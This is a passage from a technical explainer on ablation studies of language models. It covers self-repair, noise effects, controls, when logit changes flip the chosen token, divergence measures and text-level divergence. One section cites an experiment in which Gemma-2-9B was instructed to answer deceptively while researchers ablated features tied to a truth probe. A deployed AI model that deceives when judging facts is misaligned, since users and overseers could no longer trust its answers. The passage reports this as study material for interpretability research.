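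These results come from ablating whole layers on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on general text and looked for the same phenomenon, which they call self-repair. They tracked the logit of the correct next token instead of that of the top token. They define self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that doesn't show up as a drop in the final logit. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

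They measured this for every head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the measurement on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the later parts of the model overcompensated, so the correct token's logit was higher after the ablation than before. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the result of ablating them.

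Part of the explanation is that the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the final multiplication. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If two tokens are 10 logits apart, a 2% increase in scale widens the gap by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They warn that the figure is only a rough guide, because they had to cap extreme values to get a meaningful average.

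The strength of this rescaling depends on the replacement value. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, zero ablation shrank the divisor in every case, mean ablation in 98.75% of cases and resample ablation in 90.66%. Zero ablation of another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although that head had been contributing to it.

Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that, like the late feed-forward layers above, suppress the correct token less once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most effective neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

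A small drop can therefore mean that the component does nothing, that the model has a substitute for it, or that later layers normally cancel part of its effect. Comparing the direct effect with the total effect helps distinguish these cases. But measuring the direct effect can't replace the ablation. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because they supply information that later layers use.

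Which of the two effects should be called "importance" depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how the intact model reached its answer should count a head that supplied the answer as important, even if another head would have supplied it after the ablation. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by removing the head needs the total effect. For people who only want to sort components into important and unimportant ones, Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after partial self-repair. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

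It is also unclear why self-repair happens, since a model never encounters ablations in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that a later one does it if no earlier one has. They call the idea speculative and also give evidence against it. For instance, they have the impression that heads that copy repeated text show no self-repair.

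### How damage alone lowers a confident prediction

A drop can also be too large because the ablation has disturbed the model in a way unrelated to the component's job. The following calculation isn't from a published study, but it needs only the softmax. Suppose there are just two possible tokens, and the top token leads by a logit difference of d. Its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Now let the ablation add random noise ε to d, with an average of zero and a variance of s². The noise favours neither token. For small ε, a second-order expansion gives

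change in p ≈ p(1 − p)ε + ½p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)ε²

On average the first term vanishes, because ε is as much positive as negative, and ε² becomes s²:

average change in p ≈ ½p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)s²

At p = 0.9 and s = 1, this is ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 × (−0.8) = −0.036, a drop of 3.6 percentage points. The drop occurs because a token with a high probability has more room to fall than to rise. For example, if the noise is either +1 or −1 with equal chance, the probability either rises 6.1 points from 0.90 to 0.961 or falls 13.2 points to 0.768.

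This effect depends on the starting probability. With s = 1, the average drop is zero at 0.5, largest at about 0.79, where the top token loses 4.8 percentage points, and 0.5 points at 0.99. The drop is also proportional to the square of s, so halving s cuts it to a quarter. If researchers instead track a correct answer that starts at 0.1, noise with s = 1 raises its probability by 3.6 points on average.

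Noise with an average of zero still lowers the log-probability of the top token, by about ½p(1 − p)s² on average. It leaves the average logit difference d unchanged, though d still falls if the damage flattens the distribution.

An ablation that only added noise would therefore be expected to cause a drop of a few points on confident prompts. Nobody knows in advance how much noise a given ablation adds, so researchers estimate it by ablating other components as controls. They choose these either from anywhere in the model (a random control) or from the same layers (a layer-matched control), because damage in an early layer passes through more of the model than damage in a late one. Ablating a head that writes unusually large vectors into the residual stream may still do more arbitrary damage than ablating its neighbours, and neither control corrects for this.

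### A test with matched controls

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applies these precautions to GPT-2 small. The first problem, found before any measurement, was in the ablation code. Each layer of this model places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them, and adds the result to the residual stream. Ablating a single head requires setting its output to zero before the mixing. The code Huang was checking instead set one twelfth of the mixed result to zero, which removed contributions from all the heads.

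Huang found this mistake in existing code. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between the effects from the wrong and right versions was only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The wrong version still produced numbers and a ranking, so nothing in the output would have revealed the error.

The main experiment used a copying task. The model read four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. For comparison, Huang used simple additions of numbers from 1 to 20. Huang scored 200 examples of each task by teacher forcing.

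| | Copying | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct top tokens | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Mean log-probability of the correct answer | −0.83 | −7.44 |

The accuracies show why a binary score is a poor measure here. On addition the model gets everything wrong, so no ablation can lower its accuracy. On copying it gets almost everything right, and an ablation can make it much less confident without changing any answer. The log-probability can still change in both cases. On copying, its mean of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of only about 0.44 for the right word, which was enough to make that word the top token almost every time.

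Huang ablated heads one at a time on half of the copying examples and selected the five whose ablation lowered the log-probability most. Huang then measured these five on the other half, to guard against selecting heads whose effect was large only by chance. Four of the five were in the first two layers and one was in the last. On the new examples, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which would reduce a typical probability of 0.44 to about 0.29.

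For the controls, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads. The average effect was 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched ones, and none of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the examples, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The effect is therefore repeatable and far larger than the effect of ablating an arbitrary head. Huang ablated the heads one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if all five were missing and could no longer make up for one another.

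The heads may not have a role specific to copying. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums, by about 0.273 on average, so the difference between the tasks was 0.139. About 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then ran the experiment once more with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets had one at least as large (p = 0.274). Huang concludes that the heads have a real effect on copying but that the evidence doesn't establish a role specific to it.

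Measuring the effect in log-probability may have made specificity harder to detect, because this scale gives more weight to answers that were already unlikely. The same small drop in logit lowers the log-probability nearly twice as much for a sum with a probability near zero as for a copied word at 0.44. The random sets have the same bias, so comparing against them is fairer than using the raw difference. Still, a comparison task where the model was similarly confident would have been a better test.

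Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model. The misplaced ablation was again unrelated to the correct one, and five selected heads again had a much larger effect than either control. This time the difference between copying and addition was clear, at 0.492 against 0.023 for random sets (p = 0.001). DistilGPT2 was less accurate at copying (90.0% correct), so the ceiling did not recur.

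The study has one author and covers two small, closely related older models, one way of dividing the examples and one comparison task. It also uses only zero ablation, the method that agreed least with counterfactual ablation in Li and Janson's comparison. Huang acknowledges that some of the measured effect could come from giving later layers a value they never received in training. Huang also zeroed the random and layer-matched heads, so these controls account for the part of this effect that is common to all heads. They don't rule out the possibility that zeroing disrupts some heads more than others. Repeating the study with mean or resample ablation could check this.

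## When does a fall in probability change the chosen token?

Under greedy decoding, an ablation changes the next token only if another token becomes more likely than the original top token. Whether this happens depends on how far the ablation moves the probabilities and on the margin, which is the top token's lead over the runner-up. The margin is 0.86 in probability (3.11 in logits) on prompt A and 0.02 (0.069 in logits) on prompt B.

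### The conditions for a flip

The simplest condition uses only the original top token's probability in the ablated model. If it is above one half, the other tokens together have less than one half, so none of them can overtake it. On prompt A the top token keeps a probability of 0.55, so we can tell that the chosen token stays the same without checking the runner-up. On prompt B the top token starts at only 0.30, so the condition doesn't help.

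A fall in a token's probability to below one half doesn't by itself change which token is chosen. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated a group of attention pieces, the probability of the closing bracket fell to 0.498, but only a token with nearly all of the remaining 0.502 could have overtaken it.

A sharper condition uses logits. Softmax keeps tokens in the order of their logits, so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Let z₁ be the top token's logit and zⱼ that of some other token, and suppose the ablation changes them by Δ₁ and Δⱼ. The other token overtakes the top token if

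Δⱼ − Δ₁ > z₁ − zⱼ

The right-hand side is smallest for the runner-up, where it equals the margin in logits. A flip therefore requires the ablation to shift the difference between two logits by more than the margin. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models by reinforcement learning, gives the same condition and a typical margin of 1 to 3 logits in mathematics and code. The ablation on prompt A shifts the difference by 2, less than the margin of 3.11, while the one on prompt B shifts it by 0.1, more than the margin of 0.069.

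Two modest logit changes can together change the chosen token, because only the difference between the top token's logit and the runner-up's matters. If an ablation on prompt A lowered the top token's logit by 1.6 and raised the runner-up's by 1.6, the difference would shift by 3.2 and the runner-up would be chosen. A researcher who followed only the top token's logit would see a loss of 1.6, which is smaller than the loss of 2 that doesn't change the chosen token.

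The size of the probability drop doesn't show whether the chosen token changes either. If an ablation lowers only the top token's logit, the two leading tokens tie when the top token's probability falls to 0.286, which is the same on both prompts by coincidence. That is a drop of 0.614 on prompt A and 0.014 on prompt B.

A third condition uses total variation, which measures change across the whole distribution. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the margin in probability. Let p be the intact model's distribution and q the ablated model's, and suppose the top token changes from i to j.

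1. Token j is on top in the ablated model, so q(j) is at least as large as q(i).
2. It follows that p(i) − p(j) ≤ [p(i) − q(i)] + [q(j) − p(j)], because the right-hand side equals the left-hand side plus q(j) − q(i).
3. The first bracket is the probability that i lost and the second is the probability that j gained. Total variation equals the sum of all tokens' losses and also the sum of all their gains, so neither bracket can exceed it.
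4. The margin is at most p(i) − p(j), since no token other than i had a higher probability than the runner-up. The margin is therefore at most twice the total variation.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Top token's probability after the ablation | 0.55 | 0.279 |
| Shift in the logit difference | 2 | 0.1 |
| Margin in logits | 3.11 | 0.069 |
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.021 |
| Half the margin in probability | 0.43 | 0.01 |
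| Flip | No | Yes |

Any one of the conditions rules out a flip on prompt A. None of them rules it out on prompt B, but that doesn't prove a flip occurs, because the direction of the change also matters. An ablation that raised the top token's logit on prompt B by 0.1 would also produce a total variation of 0.021, but it would widen the margin.

The probability drop alone can't rule out a change in the chosen token. Suppose the top token on prompt B stayed at 0.30 while the runner-up rose from 0.28 to 0.31, with the extra 0.03 coming from less likely tokens. The probability drop would be zero, but the chosen token would change. The total variation would be 0.03, which is large enough for a change to be possible.

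### How many flips to expect over a text

The conditions apply to one position at a time. To find out how many tokens change over a long text, Almeida Felicio studied compression, which makes a model smaller or faster but slightly changes its predictions. She made 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using nine families of methods. Several round the model's weights or its stored attention values to fewer bits, others set individual weights to zero, one removes whole layers, and one adds random noise to the weights.

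She ran each copy and its original by teacher forcing on the same text, drawn from five collections, and counted the positions where their top tokens differed. She also averaged the total variation and the KL divergence over all positions. The fraction of positions where the top token differed, divided by the average total variation, had a median of 1.05 across the copies and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of them. If the average total variation is 0.04, we can therefore expect the top token to change at about 4% of positions.

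A simplified version of her argument shows why the ratio is close to 1. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position and margins of every size are equally common, with a fraction ρ of positions per logit of margin. Let the perturbation shift each margin by a small amount ε, down as often as up. A position flips if its margin is smaller than ε and the shift is downward, so the flip rate is ρε/2. The amount of probability that moves between the two tokens at each position is about ε × p(1 − p), as in the formula for small drops. Since p(1 − p) is also the rate at which p rises with the margin, adding up these amounts over all margins gives ρε times the rise in p from 0.5 to 1. The average total variation is therefore ρε/2, the same as the flip rate.

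Real text differs from this picture in two ways. Wide margins are rarer than narrow ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. These two differences nearly cancel in her data. Both grow when the model's predictions are more spread out.

The ratio describes averages and is useless for a single position, as prompts A and B show. It also isn't a consequence of the proof above, which guarantees something much weaker. Positions with a margin below some value h may all flip. Any other position needs a total variation of at least h/2, and the share of positions that reach this can't exceed twice the average total variation divided by h. So

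flip rate ≤ share of positions with a margin below h + 2 × (average total variation) / h

For example, if 5% of positions have a margin below 0.1 and the average total variation is 0.002, at most 9% of tokens can flip. The bound held for every copy Almeida Felicio checked, but the number of flips was typically only 16% of the maximum.

She also examined KL divergence, which most compression reports use. For a given model and type of text, the number of flips grows roughly as the square root of KL, so quadrupling KL roughly doubles the flips. This is because a small perturbation of size ε moves the margins in proportion to ε, while KL grows as ε² because it is at its minimum when nothing changes. The fitted exponents are near one half, but for 30 of 52 combinations of model and text, they differ from it by more than chance would explain.

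The factor that converts the square root of KL into flips is far less stable. Across models and texts, it ranges from 0.130 to 0.565, a fourfold difference. For a single model, changing only the type of text changes it by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

Most of this variation comes from averaging KL before taking the root. For example, one 100-token passage might have a KL of 0.01 at every position, while another has a KL of 0.25 at four positions and zero at the rest. Both have an average KL of 0.01, whose square root is 0.1. But the number of flips depends on the root at each position, and the average of those roots is 0.1 in the first passage and only 0.02 in the second. Almeida Felicio found the same pattern in her data. On school mathematics problems, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens account for most of the KL, a given average KL corresponds to fewer flips than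 on ordinary prose. Averaging total variation avoids this problem because total variation grows in proportion to ε at every position.

This makes comparisons between reports less reliable. She paired copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and asked how often the copy with more flips had the lower KL. This happened in 0.2% of pairs that shared a model and a type of text, but in 10.8% of pairs that shared neither. With total variation instead of KL, the figure for pairs that shared neither was 1.3%. If this result carries over to ablations, a study that ranks components by KL on a single set of prompts would be less prone to this kind of disagreement than a comparison across models and types of text.

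Some flips have little to do with the perturbation. Many models compute in a 16-bit number format with so few digits that logits can only take values 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. The two leading tokens therefore had exactly the same logit at 0.15% to 6.21% of the positions, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16%. A very small disturbance can then change which one comes first. With steps of 0.25, prompt B's margin of 0.069 would usually round to zero. In her analysis of margins, Almeida Felicio avoided this problem by computing the final logits in 32-bit numbers, which would also help in an ablation study that counts flips.

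### How well the pattern held up

Almeida Felicio designed most of her analyses as the results came in, so the tests she registered in advance deserve more weight. In the first test, she made five predictions about computer code, a type of text she had not used before, and checked them on eight of the 19 models. Two predictions, the near-square-root growth and the ratio of flips to total variation, held for all eight. She had registered a wide tolerance for the ratio, from 0.76 to 1.29, but the observed values all lay between 0.98 and 1.05.

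The other three predictions concerned KL and failed for at least half of the models:

- She predicted each model's conversion factor from how unevenly KL was spread over the text. The prediction missed its 15% tolerance in five models.
- She expected the ratio of average total variation to the average root of KL to stay in its earlier range. It did so in only four.
- She expected every family of perturbations to stay within 5.5% of a shared curve. This failed in all eight models, with deviations of up to 43%. The criterion was stricter than her original claim, and only 38% of the earlier results would have met it.

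The second test used three new models and included compressed copies that other developers had released or that ran on real compression software instead of a simulation. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed within the earlier range for 37 of these 38 copies. On code, however, the median ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and just below the registered minimum of 0.99 for another model. Another prediction was that total variation would carry over from one type of text to another with an error of at most 10%, but the error for Mistral-Nemo was 15.6%. The errors for KL were much larger, from 34% to 53%.

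*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) provides a separate check on a model that chooses from a fixed list of options in a single pass instead of writing text. When the model's weights had fewer bits, the median number of changed decisions per unit of total variation was 0.92 (range 0.81 to 1.08).

Flip rates may level off when the perturbation is severe, but a rate near 40% can't be a general ceiling. *What Broke & Why* compares two kinds of compression that changed about 40% and 42.8% of a model's tokens. It suggests that every sufficiently strong perturbation levels off near the same rate, which depends on how wide the margins are. In Almeida Felicio's experiments, however, rounding the weights to 2 bits flipped 94% to 100% of the tokens.

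### From whole models to single components

Most of the methods in these experiments change weights in every layer at once, whereas an ablation removes one head, one neuron or one small group of features. The half-probability rule, the margin in logits and the bound from total variation follow from arithmetic, so they hold for any ablation. The ratio of about 1, however, was observed under compression, and Almeida Felicio's data don't test whether it also applies to ablating a single component.

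Almeida Felicio's nearest case to an ablation is the removal of whole layers, which is equivalent to zero-ablating everything those layers would add to the residual stream. This family deviated most from the rest, with 5.5% fewer flips than a curve fitted to the other families predicts from the KL. It was also the only family whose deviation remained statistically significant after a correction for testing nine families. The gap is small, but it rests on only 24 of the 802 copies, and even one layer contains many heads and thousands of neurons. She expects the ratio to fail where a perturbation doesn't move the logits the way random noise does.

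The simplified calculation assumes that shifts go up as often as down. This was true of compression, where the typical share of downward shifts was 50.4% among positions with narrow margins. But ablating a component that supports the top token lowers the margin nearly every time. If all the shifts were downward, the flip rate would double to ρε while the total variation stayed at ρε/2, giving two flips per unit of total variation. If the component opposed the top token, ablating it would widen every margin and cause no flips. An ablation could also shrink all the logits in proportion, which would change the probabilities at every position but never the order of the tokens. So for a single component, the ratio of flips to total variation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0 and 2, even in this idealised setting.

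### Components that move probabilities but seldom the answer

The difference between lowering a token's probability and changing the chosen token is central to a dispute about how models store facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed that a model stores a fact such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" in usually two to five feed-forward neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They found these neurons by tracking how the probability of the right answer changes with each neuron's activation. When they set the selected neurons to zero, the right answer became less likely and the probabilities of other tokens hardly changed.

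In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar, where right and wrong answers are easier to define. They used BERT, an older model that fills in a missing word, and sentences in which a word such as "those" has to agree with a noun such as "horses". They found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero raised the probability of most singular words and lowered the probability of plural words, including some not used in the search, such as "both" and "several".

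Niu and colleagues then checked how often the model still preferred the correct form to the incorrect one. Editing the neurons reduced the share of correct choices from 100% to 94.8% in the most affected set of sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points in three other sets. Their measure of probability change helps explain how the effects on probability could be large when these reductions were small. They divided each change by the smaller of the two probabilities, before or after the edit. A change can be large on this relative scale and still leave the correct form much more probable than the incorrect one.

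For facts, Niu and colleagues cite reliability measurements that Yao and colleagues published in 2023. Reliability is the share of attempts in which changing the knowledge neurons replaces the model's answer with a chosen new one. Across two models and two sets of questions, it ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%. This is a harder test than whether the answer changes at all, since the model has to switch to one particular new answer. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold a lot of relevant information but that "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model".

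Other neurons change probabilities without favouring any particular answer. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons". They are named after the entropy of a distribution, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. These neurons are in the last layer and write large vectors into the residual stream. The model's final matrix maps these vectors to almost zero, so they barely affect the logits directly. But they increase the length of the residual stream vector, so the final rescaling shrinks all the differences between logits by about the same factor, as a higher temperature would.

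On prompt A, halving every logit would reduce the odds of the top token against the runner-up from 22.5 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1, but shrinking all the logits by the same factor, however large, would never put the runner-up ahead. In Llama-2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of last-layer neurons with their means, one neuron at a time, over 4,000 tokens. For a distinct group of neurons, this markedly changed the entropy but hardly ever changed the top token.

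Ablating an entropy neuron can make the model more confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated so that the model could predict the second copy from the first. They capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, and the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. When entropy falls this way, the probability of an already likely top token tends to rise, so the probability drop is negative.

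They argue that the neuron limits the loss from confident mistakes. In one example, the model strongly expected "otherapy" after "my experience of Skin Peeling and Mes", which would have completed "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active at that point and lowered the model's confidence in its prediction. In general, it slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and greatly reduces the loss on confident errors.

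Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. Like entropy neurons, they regulate confidence, but they do so by moving the output distribution towards or away from overall token frequencies. Because they treat common and rare tokens differently, ablating one could in principle change whether the model chooses a common token or a rare one, even where ablating an entropy neuron could not.

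### Removing more can flip fewer answers

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the number of flips did not grow as the ablation got larger in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements, and it replied "True" or "False". They counted a flip when the answer with the higher logit changed.

They studied a truth probe, a direction in the model's activations that can be used to classify statements as true or false. They selected features from the 16,384 feature directions in one layer that closely matched the probe and to which the model's answer was sensitive. They called these "shared features" and ablated them in order of importance.

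| Shared features ablated | Share of answers flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 |
| 54 | 0.27 |
| 96 | 0.31 |
| 126 (all of them) | 0.10 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the decline to features at the bottom of the ranking, which push the margin in the opposite direction to those at the top. A general breakdown doesn't explain it, because the model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout. The average signed margin supports their explanation. It fell from 2.28 in the intact model to 0.10 with 96 features removed and then recovered to 1.87, while the average absolute margin stayed between 1.7 and 2.8.

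Suppose "True" leads "False" by 2 logits. Removing a group of features that contributes 2.5 to this lead puts "False" ahead by 0.5. If another group contributes −1.5, removing it as well puts "True" back ahead by 1. The larger ablation changes more of the model but leaves the answer the same, so testing only the full set would understate how much these features matter.

The individual flips also went mostly in one direction. In a run on 800 statements with 16 features removed, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Part of the imbalance arises because the intact model answered "True" 710 times, but about 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with about 4% of the "False" ones. The compression experiments showed no such one-sided shift. In a similar test, two of the twelve categories of statement had no flips, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that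 the margins there were too wide for a small ablation to overcome.

Their figures allow a rough comparison with Almeida Felicio's. Ablating 16 shared features produced an average KL of 0.11 and flipped 12.1% of answers, or 0.36 flips per unit of the square root of KL. Ablating the 16 features that best matched the probe produced a KL of 0.05 and flipped 6.1%, or 0.27. Both values fall inside her range of 0.130 to 0.565, but that range is so wide that the agreement is weak support. The results also come from one layer of one model on a single task with two possible answers.

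Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, report a related reversal for attention heads. They trained a second model to recognise patterns in where a code-writing model's heads direct their attention, and used these patterns to predict whether the code-writing model's next piece of Java code would be correct. Selectively removing some of the heads that mattered for this prediction raised next-token accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made it collapse. Accuracy differs from a flip rate because it doesn't change when one wrong token replaces another. Still, a flip count alone would not have distinguished the early improvements from the later damage.

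### Whether a drop without a flip counts as importance

Niu and colleagues treat a fall in probability that leaves the chosen token unchanged as weak evidence that a neuron stores a fact. If a model still gives the old answer after researchers edit that neuron, it must be relying on something else. Whether the chosen token changes is also the right test for anyone who wants to control what a model writes under greedy decoding, because the model outputs the same token as long as that token remains the most probable, however far its probability falls.

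The argument for counting the drop starts with Heimersheim and Nanda's objection to binary measures, since the margin depends on the whole model and not only on the ablated component. A flip count counts only the ablation on prompt B, although it changes the logit by one-twentieth as much as the ablation on prompt A.

Effects that cause no flip alone can also combine to cause one. Suppose two components each contributed 2 logits to the top token on prompt A and their effects added up. Removing either would leave the token in place, but removing both would exceed the margin of 3.11 and flip it. Testing one component at a time and counting only flips would miss both effects. Checking only the top token also can't detect the apparent role of the entropy neurons, which is to set the model's confidence.

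The low flip rates that Niu and colleagues report are therefore good evidence that a few neurons don't decide the answer by themselves, but much weaker evidence that the neurons contribute little. Many components might each supply part of a wide margin, and later layers might compensate for some of the loss. A researcher can separate the two questions by reporting the shift in the logit difference, which measures the contribution, alongside the margin. The shift as a percentage of the margin shows how close the contribution came to deciding the token. It is 64% on prompt A and 145% on prompt B.

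Flips also differ in their consequences. Almeida Felicio compared two ways of setting weights to zero in Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL and nearly the same flip rate on school mathematics problems. One lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, and the other raised it by 4.8 points.

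## How does one changed token become a changed text?

One changed token can change everything after it under greedy decoding, because each generated token becomes part of the input for later tokens. Running the ablated model once over the intact model's text is enough to find where the two texts first differ. How likely they are to differ depends on the length of the text and the positions where the ablation acts. Rounding differences can also change the text, even without an ablation.

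### How a flip spreads

Take Bushnaq and colleagues' ablation that changed "her" to "his" after "The princess lost". If both versions of the model keep writing, the difference spreads in this way:

1. The intact model adds "her" to its text, and the ablated model adds "his".
2. Each model predicts the next token from its own longer text, so the logits there differ both because of the ablation and because of the different word.
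3. If the models again choose different tokens, their texts differ in two places, and the next prediction starts from contexts that are further apart.

From the second step on, the texts could keep differing even without the ablation. Researchers can test this by adding "his" to the intact model's text by hand and letting the model continue. If it writes what the ablated model wrote, the ablation mattered only for that one token.

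### Finding the first difference in one pass

*Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure how far a compressed model's text follows the original model's. The method works for any two models, including an intact and an ablated one. The intact model first writes a text by greedy decoding. The ablated model then runs on that text by teacher forcing, and researchers compare its top token at each position with the token the intact model wrote there.

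Under greedy decoding, the ablated model generates the same text as the intact model if and only if the two models agree at every position of the intact model's text. If they do, the ablated model's first token matches, so it has the same context for its second token, which also matches, and so on to the end. If they first disagree at the twelfth token, the ablated model generates the same eleven tokens and then a different one.

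The first divergent token is the position of the first disagreement. Deiseroth and colleagues record it as the number of matching tokens before it, which would be 11 in this example. The result is the same if the models swap roles. But the test requires the intact model's own greedy text. Flips on a web page, such as those Almeida Felicio counted, don't show whether generated text changes, because the intact model might never have written that page.

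A second measure, the share of divergent tokens, covers all the disagreements, not just the first. Despite its name, it is defined as the number of times someone would have to correct the ablated model for it to reproduce the intact model's text. Dividing this count by the text's length gives the flip rate on that text. If the models disagree at tokens 12, 13 and 80, the count is 3, but only the disagreement at token 12 is certain to appear in free generation, because the ablated model would have a different context from token 13 onward.

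### Why perplexity can miss the change

Compression studies often report perplexity instead, which measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens, so lower is better. Deiseroth and colleagues prove that two models' perplexities can be as close as one likes while their top tokens differ at every position:

1. Take a model whose top token leads the runner-up by less than a tiny amount δ, in logits, at every position.
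2. Raise each runner-up's logit by δ. Every position flips.
3. No logit has moved by more than δ, and perplexity changes smoothly with the logits, so a small enough δ keeps the change in perplexity below any chosen limit.

Prompt B gives a less extreme example. If a long text had prompt B's probabilities at every position, and its tokens occurred as often as the intact model predicts, the ablation would change the most likely token at every position but raise perplexity by only about 0.1%. Real text isn't made up entirely of near-ties, so the proof shows that perplexity can miss such changes but doesn't show how much it usually misses.

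Measuring the ablated model's perplexity on the intact model's greedy text is more informative. A token can lose first place only if its probability is at most one half, so every flip adds at least ln 2 to the total negative log-probability. It follows that

number of flips ≤ length × ln(perplexity) / ln 2

For a 100-token text and a perplexity of 1.05, the limit is 7 flips. But a high perplexity doesn't imply many flips. A model compared with itself has no flips, yet on a text made up of positions like prompt B its perplexity would be 3.33, and the limit would be higher than the number of tokens.

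### An early use on Llama-2

Deiseroth and colleagues used the first divergent token to decide which weights to remove from Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model. They set a few more of the smallest weights to zero in one component at a time and counted the tokens generated before the text first differed from the original model's. They then removed the most weights from the components that could lose many without an early change in the text. After eight rounds, with some retraining in each, 25% of the weights remained. Of the 160 attention matrices, 40 had lost more than 90% of their weights and 15 were gone completely.

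The pruning method preserved much of the model's ability to predict text. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 8.1, compared with 13.5 for a model pruned equally everywhere. But the pruned model's greedy text matched the original's for only 5.5 tokens on average, compared with 3.5 for equal pruning.

The first divergent token was a more useful measure for small changes. When they removed 0.1% of a component's weights, it distinguished removing the smallest weights from removing random ones, while perplexity did no better than guessing. They also converted 150 components of Llama-2-7B to 8-bit numbers. Choosing the components by perplexity gave a perplexity of 5.500 and 46.3 matching tokens, while choosing them by first divergent token gave 5.489 and 71.7. Choosing by first divergent token naturally favors the count of matching tokens, but it did no worse on perplexity.

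### How length multiplies the risk

If each position flips independently with probability f, a text of L tokens stays unchanged with probability (1 − f)ᴸ.

| Flip rate | 20 tokens unchanged | 100 tokens unchanged | 500 tokens unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost none |

At a flip rate of 1%, half of all texts have changed by token 69, so the share of changed texts is a poor way to rank components when the texts are long. At 500 tokens, an ablation with a 1% flip rate changes 99.3% of texts, and one with a 2% rate changes nearly all of them. The position of the first divergent token still distinguishes the two ablations. If the texts are long enough, the average number of matching tokens before it is about 99 at the 1% rate and 49 at the 2% rate.

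Real flips may cluster, which leaves more texts unchanged only if it concentrates the flips in fewer texts. Suppose the average rate is still 1%, but half of the texts have a rate of 0.2% and the other half 1.8%. Then 49% of 100-token texts and 18% of 500-token texts stay the same, compared with 37% and 0.7% when every text has the same rate. Bursts of flips have a similar effect, because only the first flip in a text adds to the number of changed texts. If flips always came in groups of five, 82% of 100-token texts would stay the same. But if every 100-token text contained exactly one flip, the average rate would also be 1% and every text would change.

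*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) provides figures for checking the formula, although it did not involve ablation. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems first one at a time and then 32 at once, which slightly changes how the computer rounds its numbers. There were 197 flips over 256 answers averaging 119 tokens, a rate of 0.65%. The formula predicts that 54% of the answers would change, and 53.8% did. A version of the model trained to have wider margins had 128 flips. The formula predicts that 39% of its answers would change, and 38.1% did.

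The flips in this experiment were evidently not concentrated in a few answers. Flips caused by an ablation may be more concentrated. Rounding can flip a token wherever the top two candidates are nearly tied, but removing a head that continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" might flip many tokens in texts with lists and none in other texts.

### One position, the prompt or every step

The length calculation assumes that the ablation can cause a flip at every position. Whether this is true depends on where researchers apply the ablation, because a transformer stores vectors called keys and values for each position it has processed, and attention heads at later positions use them. An ablation can change these stored vectors as well as the current prediction.

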